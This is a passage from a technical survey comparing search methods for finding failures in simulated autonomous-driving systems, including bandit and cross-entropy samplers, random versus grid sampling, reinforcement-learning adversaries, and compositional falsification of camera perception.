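Cross-entropy sampling keeps a probability distribution over the parameters, rather than a set of tests. In the version Corso and colleagues describe, the search draws a batch of tests from the distribution and sets a threshold so that a fixed share of them, often between 1% and 20%, scores below it. It then refits the distribution to those low-scoring tests and draws the next batch. Because the search resets the threshold for each batch, it can make progress before it finds a failure.

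The method assumes that low scores cluster in a shape the distribution can represent. A single bell curve, for example, cannot represent two separate failure regions. The distribution can also narrow even where a parameter has no effect on the scores. Suppose ten emergency-brake tests survive from each batch and the search fits a bell curve to each parameter. Outside the glare window, the sun's position doesn't affect which tests survive. But refitting a bell curve to ten values shrinks its variance by a tenth on average, so after 20 batches the standard deviation is about a third of what it was. The search then concentrates its tests around an arbitrary sun position, which may be far from the glare.

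VerifAI's version splits each parameter's range into equal buckets and adjusts their probabilities. Suppose there are five buckets and each counterexample moves a tenth of every bucket's probability to the bucket it came from. A bucket that starts at 20% has 28% after producing one counterexample and 72% after producing ten in a row. The other four then have 7% each, so the search would rarely find failures there.

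### The multi-armed bandit sampler

Viswanadha and colleagues added a sampler to VerifAI in 2021 to correct this tendency. It treats the buckets as slot machines with unknown payouts. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far can miss a better one that had an unlucky start, so the gambler has to sometimes try the others.

The sampler begins by trying every bucket once. From then on, it computes a sum for each bucket of each parameter:

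sum = (failures ÷ runs) + √(2 ln t ÷ runs)

Here "runs" and "failures" count only the tests from that bucket, and t is the total number of tests so far. The square root is an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the sampler uses the bucket and grows slowly while the sampler uses others. For each parameter, the sampler picks the bucket with the highest sum, breaking ties at random, and draws a value uniformly from that bucket. It then simulates the test and updates the counts.

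Suppose a tester fixes the sun inside the glare window, so that only speed and distance matter. After 100 invented runs, the counts for speed might be as follows:

| Speed (m/s) | Runs | Failures | Failure share | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 11–12 | 15 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 12–13 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 13–14 | 21 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
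| 14–15 | 32 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The sampler will next test a car travelling at 11 to 12 m/s, the speed range with the fewest runs so far. None of those runs failed. The formula for the margin rules out failures in this range, but the sampler has no access to the formula. Even so, it has tested the fastest cars twice as often as the slowest.

Viswanadha and colleagues write that the sampler picks the bucket that "minimizes" this quantity, but their algorithm takes the maximum. The maximum must be intended, because minimising would favour buckets already tried many times without a failure. The algorithm also gives the first term as a raw count of counterexamples, while the text defines it as a proportion. The table uses the proportion, since a count would keep growing and soon outweigh the bonus.

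This rule gives little guidance in short searches. After 30 runs, a bucket that has had six of them has a bonus of 1.07, which is more than the largest possible failure share. Early choices therefore depend mostly on which buckets have had the fewest runs.

A more serious weakness is that the sampler chooses a bucket for each parameter separately. Suppose a car fails whenever a parked van and a cyclist are on the same side of the road, and each is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Half the runs fail whichever side the van is on, and the same is true for the cyclist. Neither parameter has a bucket that fails more often than the other, so the sampler can run thousands of tests without learning that the failures happen when the two are on the same side. VerifAI's bucketed cross-entropy sampler has the same weakness. Viswanadha and colleagues suggested analysing how the parameters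 vary together, but left that to future work.

When there are several requirements, the sampler records which ones each run broke. It keeps counts only for the worst combinations so far, as ranked by the rulebook, and discards the counts for any combination that a new one outranks. *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can trap the search. Suppose five rules are strictly ranked by priority. One run breaks the four less important rules, and a later run breaks only the most important one. The second run outranks the first, so the sampler forgets which buckets led to the other four violations and has to find them again before it can break all five rules at once.

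Their own sampler adds up error values for each bucket, using the same powers of two that *ScenicRules* later adopted. The two runs score 15 and 16, and both stay in the record. The user sets a coefficient that controls how much the sampler explores. They divided driving and household-robot scenarios into ten segments, and their sampler had a higher average error value than the 2021 sampler in eight of them. In one of the other two, the end of a manoeuvre around an obstacle, the 2021 sampler found failures in 75.3% of runs and theirs in 57.1%.

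*ScenicRules* still used a bandit sampler with VerifAI in 2026. It ran each program 30 times, at about 20 seconds per run, so testing one driving agent on all 227 programs would take about 38 hours on a single simulator.

### Running simulations in parallel

Simulation takes most of a search's time, so Viswanadha and colleagues also made VerifAI run several simulators at once. They tested the change on seven CARLA scenarios based on a US government list of common pre-crash situations. Each search lasted 30 minutes, and each run lasted at most 300 time steps, or about 30 seconds of driving. The specification again required the vehicles' centres to stay at least 5 metres apart.

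With five simulators, VerifAI completed between 2.7 and 5.0 times as many runs as with one. The increase varied partly because some runs met their stopping conditions early. For the Halton sampler, the confidence interval for the failure rate shrank to between 44% and 61% of its width with one simulator. The extra runs explain this reduction, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so 5.04 times as many runs would reduce it to 45%.

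The bandit sampler found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy, but they were more varied. In the separate junction experiment with five clearance rules, the bandit sampler with priorities found violations of four rules using one simulator and all five using simulators in parallel. Without priorities, it found violations of three and four rules, respectively. Both priorities and extra runs seem to have helped, although one experiment is weak evidence.

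Blind sampling can run fully in parallel, since no test depends on another. A guided sampler running five simulators at once has to choose some tests before it has the results of others. This affects evolutionary algorithms little, because they evaluate a whole generation before choosing the next one.

### Predicting scores to save simulations

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the score at any untested point, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested points. After each run, the search updates the model and uses it to find the most promising point to test next, a step that takes far less computation than a simulation.

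One common rule subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted score and picks the point with the lowest result. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 5 metres at one point, with a standard deviation of 1, and 9 metres at another, with a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 3 and 1, so the search tests the second point. Its predicted margin is higher, but the prediction is uncertain enough that the actual margin could plausibly be lower than at the first point.

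A Gaussian process can allow for noise in the scores, which helps when the same concrete scenario gives different results. It usually assumes that scores change smoothly. If runs on either side of the glare window pass comfortably, the model may overconfidently predict a comfortable pass inside it. Gaussian processes also work poorly with many parameters or many runs. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy that combines a model of the whole space with local models of promising regions, and moves to a new region when results in the current one stop improving.

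A *surrogate* is any model that replaces the simulator and takes less compute to run. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses either a neural network or a decision tree. A neural network lets the tester use existing algorithms for attacking neural networks, which find small input changes that produce a bad output. A decision tree is easier to read. For the emergency brake, it might split the runs by sun elevation, then azimuth, then speed, and the tester can read the conditions for failure from those splits. The search can then concentrate on those conditions. The tester still has to simulate any failure the surrogate predicts, because the prediction may be wrong.

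A surrogate can't learn the effect of a condition that is missing from its training runs. If it is trained on 200 random emergency-brake runs, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes glare. In that case, it could predict the margin almost perfectly for every run it had seen, but its estimate of the smallest margin anywhere, 6.4 metres, would not account for glare.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues repeatedly refit a surrogate model and use it to choose new simulations. Their method searches for failures, identifies the most likely one and estimates the overall probability of failure. They report more accurate probability estimates with orders of magnitude fewer simulations. At the time, they were using the method to supplement the US certification process for the machine-learned parts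 of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

Earlier versions of the system under test can serve a similar purpose. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) cites work by Uesato and colleagues that used earlier versions of a trained agent to find failures in the final one. This works only if the agent learned its behaviour, and presumably only if the versions share some weaknesses.

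### Steering other road users during the run

All the methods described so far fix their parameters before the run starts. That becomes impractical when the tester wants to control a pedestrian's movement throughout the run. If a pedestrian can speed up, slow down or keep the same speed every half second, a ten-second run contains 20 decisions and about 3.5 billion possible sequences.

Reinforcement learning avoids listing them by training a *policy*, a rule that chooses the next action from the current state of the simulation. For example, the policy might slow the pedestrian down whenever the car slows down. Adaptive stress testing uses this approach to look for the most likely failure under a probability model that the tester supplies. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

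Logarithms of probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, so the most probable sequence that ends in a failure has the highest total. Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision with one leap that has a probability of 0.001, or with five ordinary moves that each have a probability of 0.5. The leap adds −6.9 to the total, assuming the rest of that run adds zero, and the five moves together add −3.5. Training therefore steers the policy towards the ordinary moves, which discourages freak behaviour if the probability model is realistic.

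The update rule depends on the learning algorithm. Policy-gradient methods adjust a neural network to make actions from high-reward runs more likely, and some limit the size of each update to keep training stable. Monte Carlo tree search instead builds a tree of action sequences. It follows the most promising branch, adds a new action, simulates the rest of the run, and uses the result to update the value of every action on that branch.

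Both need a signal to learn from. If failures are very rare, every early run ends with the same penalty, and the policy learns only to behave normally. A tester can reduce this problem by making the penalty depend on how close the run came to a failure. Corso and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can require very many simulations and that its training can be brittle. Most versions also need to read the simulator's state at every step, although one variant needs only the starting conditions and the previous actions.

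### Searching around near misses

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that takes a drive with no failure, looks for moments when it nearly failed, and searches only around them. Foresee finds the road users that came near the ego vehicle and checks whether their paths crossed the ego vehicle's path. For those whose paths did not cross, it calculates whether small changes to the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate would have brought the two within about 2 metres of each other.

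Foresee ranks these moments by risk and cuts a 6- or 10-second clip around each of the top few. It then runs four altered versions of each clip. The alterations either replace a nearby road user with another of a similar type, such as a faster car, or give the closest vehicle a random steering angle.

The main experiments used two driving agents, InterFuser and TransFuser, on 120 routes in CARLA. InterFuser completed 103 without a failure. With its best setting, Foresee took 274 ten-second clips from these drives and found 94 collisions. An exhaustive search that cut a clip around every second of each drive found 233 collisions, but such searches took about 43 days of computing in total, across both clip lengths and three repetitions.

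Across both agents, Foresee found 38% more collisions than a version that replaced its forecasting step with SelfOracle, an existing tool that flags unusual camera images. It also found more than twice as many as random clipping, though nearly all of that gain came from InterFuser. Foresee also helped on routes where DriveFuzz, an established testing tool, had found nothing, and it increased the number of failures by up to 94%.

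These figures count collisions regardless of who caused them. Foresee keeps its changes within what CARLA allows and checks that a replacement vehicle fits into its gap, but a random steering angle could turn another car straight into the ego vehicle. The reference-driver tests used for other generators would show how many of the collisions a good driver could have avoided.

Foresee also assumes that failures lie close to near misses. In clear conditions, the emergency brake passes by the smallest margin at 15 m/s and 30 metres. Neither of Foresee's alterations moves the sun, so altering that test can't reveal a failure that occurs only with the sun in a different position. The team ran a separate test in fog and rain, but set that weather by hand.

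### A common platform

Researchers have found these methods hard to compare because each team tends to build its own scenarios and connect its own driving system. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of two testing tools built on LGSVL, a simulator that its owner has since discontinued. Moving such tools to another simulator takes considerable work.

Drivora runs 12 driving systems and five testing methods on CARLA. It describes every scenario with the same low-level parameters, such as each road user's route and start time, the weather and the timing of the traffic lights. A lane change, for example, becomes a list of points for the car to follow. Cheng and colleagues call this format OpenScenario, but it is separate from the ASAM OpenSCENARIO standard. Fixed routes make different methods compatible, but unlike Scenic behaviours, they can't describe a pedestrian who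 reacts to the ego vehicle.

The evolutionary search engine mutates a set of scenarios, simulates them in parallel, and selects some for further mutation according to a score such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. The number of scenarios it completes in a given time grows almost in proportion to the number of simulators.

Cheng and colleagues have so far published demonstrations, and systematic comparisons of the methods are still to come. In one demonstration, a driving system based on a vision-language model mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and did not move. In another, the same system controlled three cars at once, and each waited for the others until none could move. That deadlock could not have occurred in a test with a single ego vehicle, whichever algorithm chose the parameters.

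## Grids, random sampling and guided search as parameters multiply

A tester with three parameters and an idle computer may not need a search algorithm. A grid, which tries every combination of a few values for each parameter, takes a few lines of code, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of k parameters make 10^k combinations, so at 30 seconds a run a grid takes about 8 hours for three parameters, 347 days for six and 9,500 years for ten. Running 100 simulators at once would allow only two more parameters in the same time.

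*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports run times of tens of seconds to several minutes per scenario in detailed simulators such as CARLA, so 30 seconds is realistic. Its emergency-braking scenario had three parameters and a budget of 3 hours. At 30 seconds a run, that allows 360 runs, enough for a grid with seven values per parameter. Its highway scenario had 11 parameters and a budget of 6 hours, which allows 720 runs at the same speed. A grid with only two values per parameter would need 2,048 runs.

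### Random sampling and the size of the failure region

If a share p of the parameter space fails, a random run misses the failure region with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one counterexample is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula, so when p is small, about 3/p runs give a 95% chance of success however many parameters the scenario has.

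However, p shrinks when a failure occurs only if several parameters take particular values at once. If each of k parameters must lie in one particular tenth of its range, p is 1/10^k. The table compares how long a full grid takes with how long random sampling needs for a 95% chance of finding the failure, again at 30 seconds a run.

| Parameters in the scenario | Full grid, ten values each | Random, if two parameters matter | Random, if all parameters matter |
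|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 6 | 347 days | 2.5 hours | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 9,500 years | 2.5 hours | 28,500 years |

When every parameter matters, random sampling takes three times as long as the grid. If the grid's values are a tenth of the range apart, one of them always falls in the critical tenth of the range, whereas random draws can miss it. Neither method is practical when ten parameters must all take critical values at once. When only two parameters matter, random sampling needs about 300 runs, however many other parameters the scenario has. A tester could get a similar result by running the grid in shuffled order and stopping at the first failure, which is effectively random sampling.

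### Parameters that do not matter

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) studied this effect in machine learning, where engineers choose settings such as the learning rate before training a network. If only one of two settings affects the result, a three-by-three grid tries three values of that setting, three times each, while nine random trials try nine different values. The repetition grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant parameters. A grid with ten values for each of ten parameters, only two of which matter, runs each combination of those two 100 million times.

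A function has a low *effective dimension* if it depends mostly on a few of its inputs. Bergstra and Bengio estimated this dimension for neural networks with seven settings on eight image-recognition tasks, and found values between one and four. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed from task to task, so no single small grid would have suited all eight. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

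Driving scenarios probably have this property too. For example, object type seemed to affect TFv6 but not four other driving agents, so a grid designed around one system's weaknesses may waste runs on another. Good network settings are easier to find than rare crashes, though, and on the easiest task they filled between an eighth and a quarter of the space.

Another experiment by Bergstra and Bengio is closer to falsification. They hid a box that filled 1% of a three- or five-dimensional space and counted how often each method hit it with up to 512 trials. When the box was a cube, a few grids did best, although most did worse than every other method. When the box was long in some directions and thin in others, no grid was competitive. The parameter along a long side hardly affects whether a trial hits the box. Grid points line up along that side, so a grid tends to hit the box several times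 or not at all. The Sobol sequence, which is similar to VerifAI's Halton sequence, beat random draws by a few percentage points, mainly between 100 and 300 trials.

Random sampling is also practical because the tester can stop at any time, add computers halfway through, or drop a run that crashed the simulator, and the completed runs still form a valid random sample.

### The emergency brake on a grid

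The emergency brake fails in about 1.7 of every 10,000 concrete scenarios. A grid with ten values for each of its four parameters takes 10,000 runs, or three and a half days. If the grid includes both ends of each range, its sun elevations are 0, 6.7, 13.3 degrees and so on, and none of them falls in the glare window between 8 and 11 degrees. Its azimuths also miss the window, since the nearest are 20 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The grid therefore finds no failures, and because the sun has no effect outside the glare window, the simulator computes the same 100 margins 100 times.

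With 10,000 random runs, the tester has an 82% chance of finding at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 17,000 runs, which take six days.

A different grid could have found more failures. With elevations of 3, 9, 15 degrees and so on, and azimuths at multiples of 36 degrees, nine of the 10,000 runs fail. If the tester keeps ten evenly spaced values per parameter but positions the grid at random, one of the elevations falls in the glare window half the time, and so does one of the azimuths. Both do so a quarter of the time, and only then does the grid find failures, about seven of them. The average is 1.7 failures, the same as for random sampling, but the grid finds none 75% of the time, compared with 18% for random sampling.

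A guided search needs far fewer runs because its score responds to speed and distance, so it soon settles on fast cars and nearby pedestrians. The whole reduction comes from these two parameters. The score does not respond to sun position, so the search has to find a position that causes a crash by chance. At 15 m/s and 30 metres, 1 in 400 sun positions does so, and a 95% probability of finding one takes about 1,200 more runs, or ten hours, provided that the search keeps drawing sun positions from the full range.

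### When a score helps

How much guidance helps depends on how the parameters combine. If each of ten parameters affects the score separately, a search can try ten values of one parameter while holding the others fixed, keep the worst, and go on to the next. It reaches the worst combination in about 100 runs, or 50 minutes, where a full grid would take 9,500 years. But if the score stays flat until all ten parameters have the right values, guided search does no better than random sampling. The emergency brake falls between these cases, because speed and distance affect its score separately but the sun's two angles do not.

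If glare built up gradually instead, the search would be much easier. For example, if the delay began to rise when each of the sun's angles came within 30 degrees of the glare window, about one sun position in seven would lower the margin for a fast car near a pedestrian. The search could follow the falling margin from there. A tester can sometimes create a similar gradual change in the score by measuring another quantity, such as the time the system takes to detect the pedestrian. This works only if that quantity gets worse before the failure.

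The starting point also matters. In the left-turn example, the car goes if the gap in traffic is at least 4 seconds, but the turn takes 4.5 seconds, so it fails when the gap is at least 4 seconds but less than 4.5. The time to spare shrinks from 3.5 seconds with an 8-second gap to half a second with a 5-second gap, so a search that starts with long gaps moves steadily towards the failures. If the search starts with gaps shorter than 4 seconds, the car waits and the score stays constant, so the score can't guide the search.

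Guided search helps little when failures are common. If one run in five fails, 14 random runs give a 95% chance of finding a failure. Apollo violated its time-to-collision rule in most of the unguided runs with a crossing pedestrian, so no guided sampler could have found a first failure much sooner.

Guided search can do worse than random sampling if the score leads away from a failure. Suppose a second fault switches the emergency brake off whenever the car is travelling below 10.05 m/s. This is 1% of the speed range, so about 300 random runs would give a 95% chance of finding the fault. If a guided search begins with 30 random runs, they have only a 26% chance of finding it. If they miss it, the scores will direct the search towards higher speeds, away from the fault.

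No search algorithm is best for every problem, as David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s with their no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible way of assigning scores to the points of a finite parameter space is equally likely, the scores of tested points carry no information about the untested ones, so it makes no difference which point is tested next. Averaged over all the assignments, every algorithm that never repeats a test does equally well, even one that moves away from low scores.

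Real driving systems are more regular than that, because a slightly faster car usually needs slightly more room. Guided search exploits such regularities, but an algorithm that assumes the wrong ones can do worse than random sampling. The same holds for ordinary software. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) cites a finding that random testing did at least as well as more sophisticated methods on container classes, which store collections of items.

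### Covering pairs instead of the whole grid

Combinatorial testing keeps the grid's fixed values but drops most of its combinations. In the pairwise version, the tests include every combination of values for any two parameters. With three yes-or-no parameters, such as rain, a parked van and a cyclist, this takes four tests instead of the full grid's eight. One test has none of the three, and each of the others has a different two. No test has all three, so the set would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

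The saving grows quickly because each test covers many pairs. With ten parameters, one test covers 45 pairs of values. If each parameter has ten values, a standard construction covers all the pairs in at most 121 tests, which take about an hour at 30 seconds a run.

Combinatorial testing suits parameters such as vehicle type or weather preset, whose values have no natural order, so a guided search has no "nearby" value to try. Pairwise tests always include a van and a cyclist on the same side of the road, a combination that VerifAI's bandit sampler cannot learn to favour.

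The emergency brake fault is harder to find because it depends on all four parameters at once. With ten values per parameter, 100 tests can cover every pair of values for any two parameters. Even with the lucky grid values, only one of those tests puts the sun in the glare window, and only 9 of the 100 possible combinations of speed and distance would make that test end in a crash, so the chance of finding the fault is about 9%. Covering every combination of all four parameters would again take the full grid of 10,000 runs. With the unlucky elevations of 6.7 and 13.3 degrees, even the full grid would miss the fault, whereas random and guided searches can draw any value in the range.

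### How much guidance added in SafePlanner

Published comparisons often change other things besides the search algorithm. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo's planning software, which sorts traffic situations into 14 "scenes", such as lane following or an unprotected left turn at traffic lights. The team identified 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code, of which 30 were suitable for testing. They combined these 30 with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle, such as cutting in from the left while slowing down, to make 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed.

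The team ran the full method and three reduced versions for nine hours each. Purely random testing found 4 bugs, or 40% of the full method's total, and nothing new after the third hour. Removing either the genetic algorithm or the structured scenarios reduced the total by 30%. These percentages imply the following numbers of bugs:

| | Without genetic algorithm | With genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
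| Random scenarios | 4 | 7 |
| Structured scenarios | 7 | 10 |

Guided search accounts for half of the increase from 4 to 10 bugs, and the structured scenarios account for the rest. With structured scenarios in both cases, guidance raised the total from 7 to 10. The version without the genetic algorithm was still finding new bugs after the full method had found its last, so a longer experiment might have narrowed the gap. Kim and colleagues give one total for each version and no measure of variation between repeated runs, and with totals this small, luck could account for a bug or two.

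One of the bugs shows why the scenarios mattered so much. Apollo would not plan a lane change if the centres of the two lanes were more than 3.8 metres apart. On one road they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car could not reach the lane it needed and stopped. Adjusting the other vehicle's speed or position would not bring a search any closer to this failure, because it depends only on the route.

### A baseline that missed its own collisions

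Random testing can also look worse than it is because of how experimenters measure it. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents MORLOT, which learns how to change the weather and move a pedestrian and another vehicle during a run. The paper reports that MORLOT found significantly more violations than random search.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same driving agent, TransFuser, in CARLA. They found that, with the default collision-detection setting in the published code, the random baseline counted a collision only if the simulator's reported distance between two objects fell to zero. In most collisions, the distance stopped just short of zero even though the collision sensor registered contact.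 MORLOT did not have this problem because its code set the distance to the threshold whenever the sensor detected a collision.

Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of three routes, for 4 hours at a time. The average numbers of violations were:

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with collision sensor | Random, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
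| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Once both methods used the sensor, they did not differ significantly in how many of the six requirements they broke. Learning had appeared better because of how the program counted collisions.

Learning can still help with this task. MORLOT stores what it learns in tables, with an entry for each combination of situation and action. It describes a situation by 19 variables and chooses among 17 actions. Even if each variable had only two values, a table would need nearly 9 million entries, far more than a 4-hour search could fill. Giamattei and colleagues replaced the tables with a neural network and gave it one objective instead of six. The new version learned an effective strategy in most of their test scenarios and significantly outperformed random testing.

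### More failures, but not clearly more variety

*Dynasto* measures the number and variety of failures separately. It tests a driving agent on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car. Reinforcement learning first trains that car over 3,000 runs to cause collisions that the agent should have avoided. A search then explores 11 parameters over 1,000 runs. Ten set the two cars' starting positions, lanes, target lanes, headings and speeds, and the last selects which learned manoeuvre to replay.

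The team tried a genetic algorithm and random sampling for the second stage, and repeated each experiment at least ten times. The genetic algorithm found more valid failures for both agents they tested, 31% more in one case. It also found about 10% more clusters of similar failures on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This does not show that the two methods find equally varied failures. The methods differed only in the last quarter of the runs, which limits how far apart their results could be. The random sampling also had an unusual advantage, because it replayed manoeuvres that had already caused collisions. In a separate comparison, where both methods had to find the other car's whole sequence of actions from scratch, the genetic algorithm clearly found more valid failures.

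In 2016, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues were already using the genetic algorithm NSGA-II to guide searches for driver-assistance failures. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) asked whether such searches find failures throughout the failure region or only in part of it. They tested an industrial automated parking system with three parameters: the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed, and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk.

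Their measure is the average distance from each known failure to the nearest failure that the search found, so a lower score is better. Suppose the emergency brake's known failures at 15 m/s in glare have the pedestrian at 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38 metres. A search that finds failures at 30, 30.5 and 31 metres scores 3.2, because most of the known failures are far from those it found. A search that finds only two failures, at 31 and 37 metres, scores 1.4.

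By this measure, random sampling covered the region better than NSGA-II on the parking system under one of three definitions of failure, and the methods tied under the two stricter ones. A swarm-based algorithm, OMOPSO, did better than NSGA-II but no better than random sampling. Averaged over this system and a program that recognizes handwritten digits, adding novelty rewards to NSGA-II closed about half the gap.

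Sorokin and colleagues trace the problem to what these algorithms optimise. Suppose one score is the car's smallest distance from the pedestrian and the other is its speed at that moment. A run that passes 0.5 metres from the pedestrian at 2 m/s may be a failure, but a run at 0.3 metres and 2.5 m/s is more dangerous on both scores, so the algorithm tends to drop the first run. It converges on the runs that no other run exceeds in danger on both scores. These runs form a curve, but the failures fill an area, so the search leaves most of that area untested.

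The argument applies to many earlier studies, including those of Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, but the experiment used only a small problem. To compute the measure, the team first had to map the failure region with tests spread evenly over the parameter space, which they consider infeasible for larger systems. Having only three parameters also made the problem easy for random sampling, which covers none of the failure region when failures are too rare for it to find any.

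### Counting failures and counting causes

A search can score well on a raw count of failures by finding the same fault repeatedly. Shimanuki and colleagues compared 18,000 random runs with 18,000 runs from a genetic algorithm, in about 135 hours of simulation, and report that the genetic algorithm significantly increased the frequency of high-risk situations. But a genetic algorithm can also raise this frequency by producing many small variations on one collision.

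Kim and colleagues collected 520 failures in 20,635 tests of Apollo and sorted them into 156 groups using Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's records. They then reduced the groups by hand to 15 causes. The most frequent cause accounted for 88 failures. The rarest accounted for only 2 but was dangerous. In both failures, Apollo hit a stopped vehicle because software meant to keep the ride comfortable prevented full braking.

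*Dynasto* automates the grouping. It turns each failing run into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, the other car brakes, collision", and counts how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one sequence into another. Clustering runs with similar sequences reduced about 200 failures per agent to about 12 patterns. A pattern may not correspond to a single cause, because different faults could make a car hit a braking vehicle, and one fault could show up in several patterns. Kim and colleagues had stronger evidence for four of their causes, because the failures disappeared when they patched the software.

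Competition organisers have changed their scoring for the same reason. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* gave each test generator a fixed amount of time to make a simulated car leave its lane, and scored the variety of the failures it found because similar failures probably expose the same problem.

A search can also aim for variety directly. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) puts several automated vehicles in one simulation. Its tool, EVITA, records an interaction whenever a vehicle changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign is the likely reason. It then uses NSGA-II to search for scenarios with many different interactions and as few vehicles as possible. EVITA triggered a wider variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an existing tool for testing several automated vehicles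 together. Variety of interactions is only a proxy for variety of faults, though, because a vehicle can change its path in many ways without doing anything wrong.

The value of finding varied failures depends on what the tester needs next. In the emergency brake example, 17,000 random runs would find about three failures, scattered over the whole failure region. A guided search that had found the failures caused by glare could collect hundreds more like them, with fast cars and nearby pedestrians. These would help engineers check a repair, but one repair might remove them all. To find the second fault, in which the brake switches off at low speed, the tester would do better to reserve a few hundred runs for random sampling, regardless of the guided search's results.

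## Searching for failures of camera and lidar perception

The emergency-brake example assumes that glare adds one second to the delay. In a real car, the delay depends on how a neural network responds to a stream of camera images, and nobody has a formula for that. To find the glare failure, a tester has to show the network images of a pedestrian under a low sun.

There are far too many possible images to search, and almost all of them are meaningless noise. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) search a much smaller space and use software to generate the images.

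### Features instead of pixels

An abstraction function turns a picture into a few meaningful numbers, and a concretisation function turns the numbers back into a picture. In one example, the pictures show a car on a desert highway, and three numbers between 0 and 1 give the car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. The point (0, 0, 0) represents a nearby car on the left in dim light, and (1, 1, 1) represents a distant car on the right in bright light. For lidar, simulation software calculates where each laser pulse would hit something and return. The tester knows the right answer without labelling anything because the software placed the car in the scene.

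Researchers in adversarial machine learning often change the pixels directly. They start with a picture that the network classifies correctly and look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, often using the network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each pixel. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. This method finds weaknesses that no arrangement of cars and weather would expose. But a search limited to small changes can't reproduce the effect of a lower sun, which alters nearly every pixel.

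A search over features can vary only what the tester has made a parameter, such as the height of the sun, so it can't produce a carefully chosen pattern of noise. One such search found the orange car that hid the traffic cones. For road safety, searching over features is usually the more useful method, because its counterexamples can occur without anyone tampering with the camera, and an engineer can describe them in words.

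### Perception errors that decide the outcome

Many perception errors are harmless. Suppose the emergency brake's camera takes ten pictures a second, and each picture where the network misses the pedestrian adds a tenth of a second to the normal delay before braking. At 10 m/s with the pedestrian 60 metres ahead, the network could miss the pedestrian in 47 pictures in a row and the car would still stop in time. At 15 m/s with the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, five misses in a row cause a collision. A tester who counted only misses would rate the harmless case about nine times worse than the collision.

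Dreossi and colleagues propose compositional falsification, which works out where perception matters before testing the perception network. The method first assumes perfect perception and searches the rest of the system for failures. This search varies only quantities such as speed and distance, so it needs no images. Any failure it finds comes from the controller or the physics. The emergency brake has no such failures, since its smallest margin without glare is 6.4 metres.

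The next step assumes the worst perception possible. A tester who knows that the detection delay never exceeds 1.5 seconds can use that delay as the worst case. The car then fails in the same combinations of speed and distance as it does in glare, about 7% of all combinations. Without such a limit, the worst case would be that the emergency brake never detects the pedestrian. Every run would then end in a collision, which would not narrow the search.

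Conditions that are safe with perfect perception but unsafe with the worst perception form the *region of uncertainty*. The method searches for the network's errors only in this region. For the emergency brake, it renders images of pedestrians 30 to 38.6 metres away in many different sunlight conditions and runs the network on them, without simulating any driving. It then runs the full simulation with the real network in the conditions where it found errors, because some of the errors may still be harmless.

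The team tried this on a simulated car approaching a stationary obstacle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relied on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to detect a car ahead, so only obstacles beyond 30 metres were in the region of uncertainty. The team sampled 1,000 points from the three features and fitted a simple function to predict where AlexNet would miss the car. AlexNet was better at detecting cars in either lane than cars in the middle of the road. The function's predictions differed from AlexNet's results on about 9% of 300 new pictures, which is accurate enough for choosing candidates to test in the full simulation.

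The full simulation gave these results for six of AlexNet's errors:

| Speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness value (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Collision |
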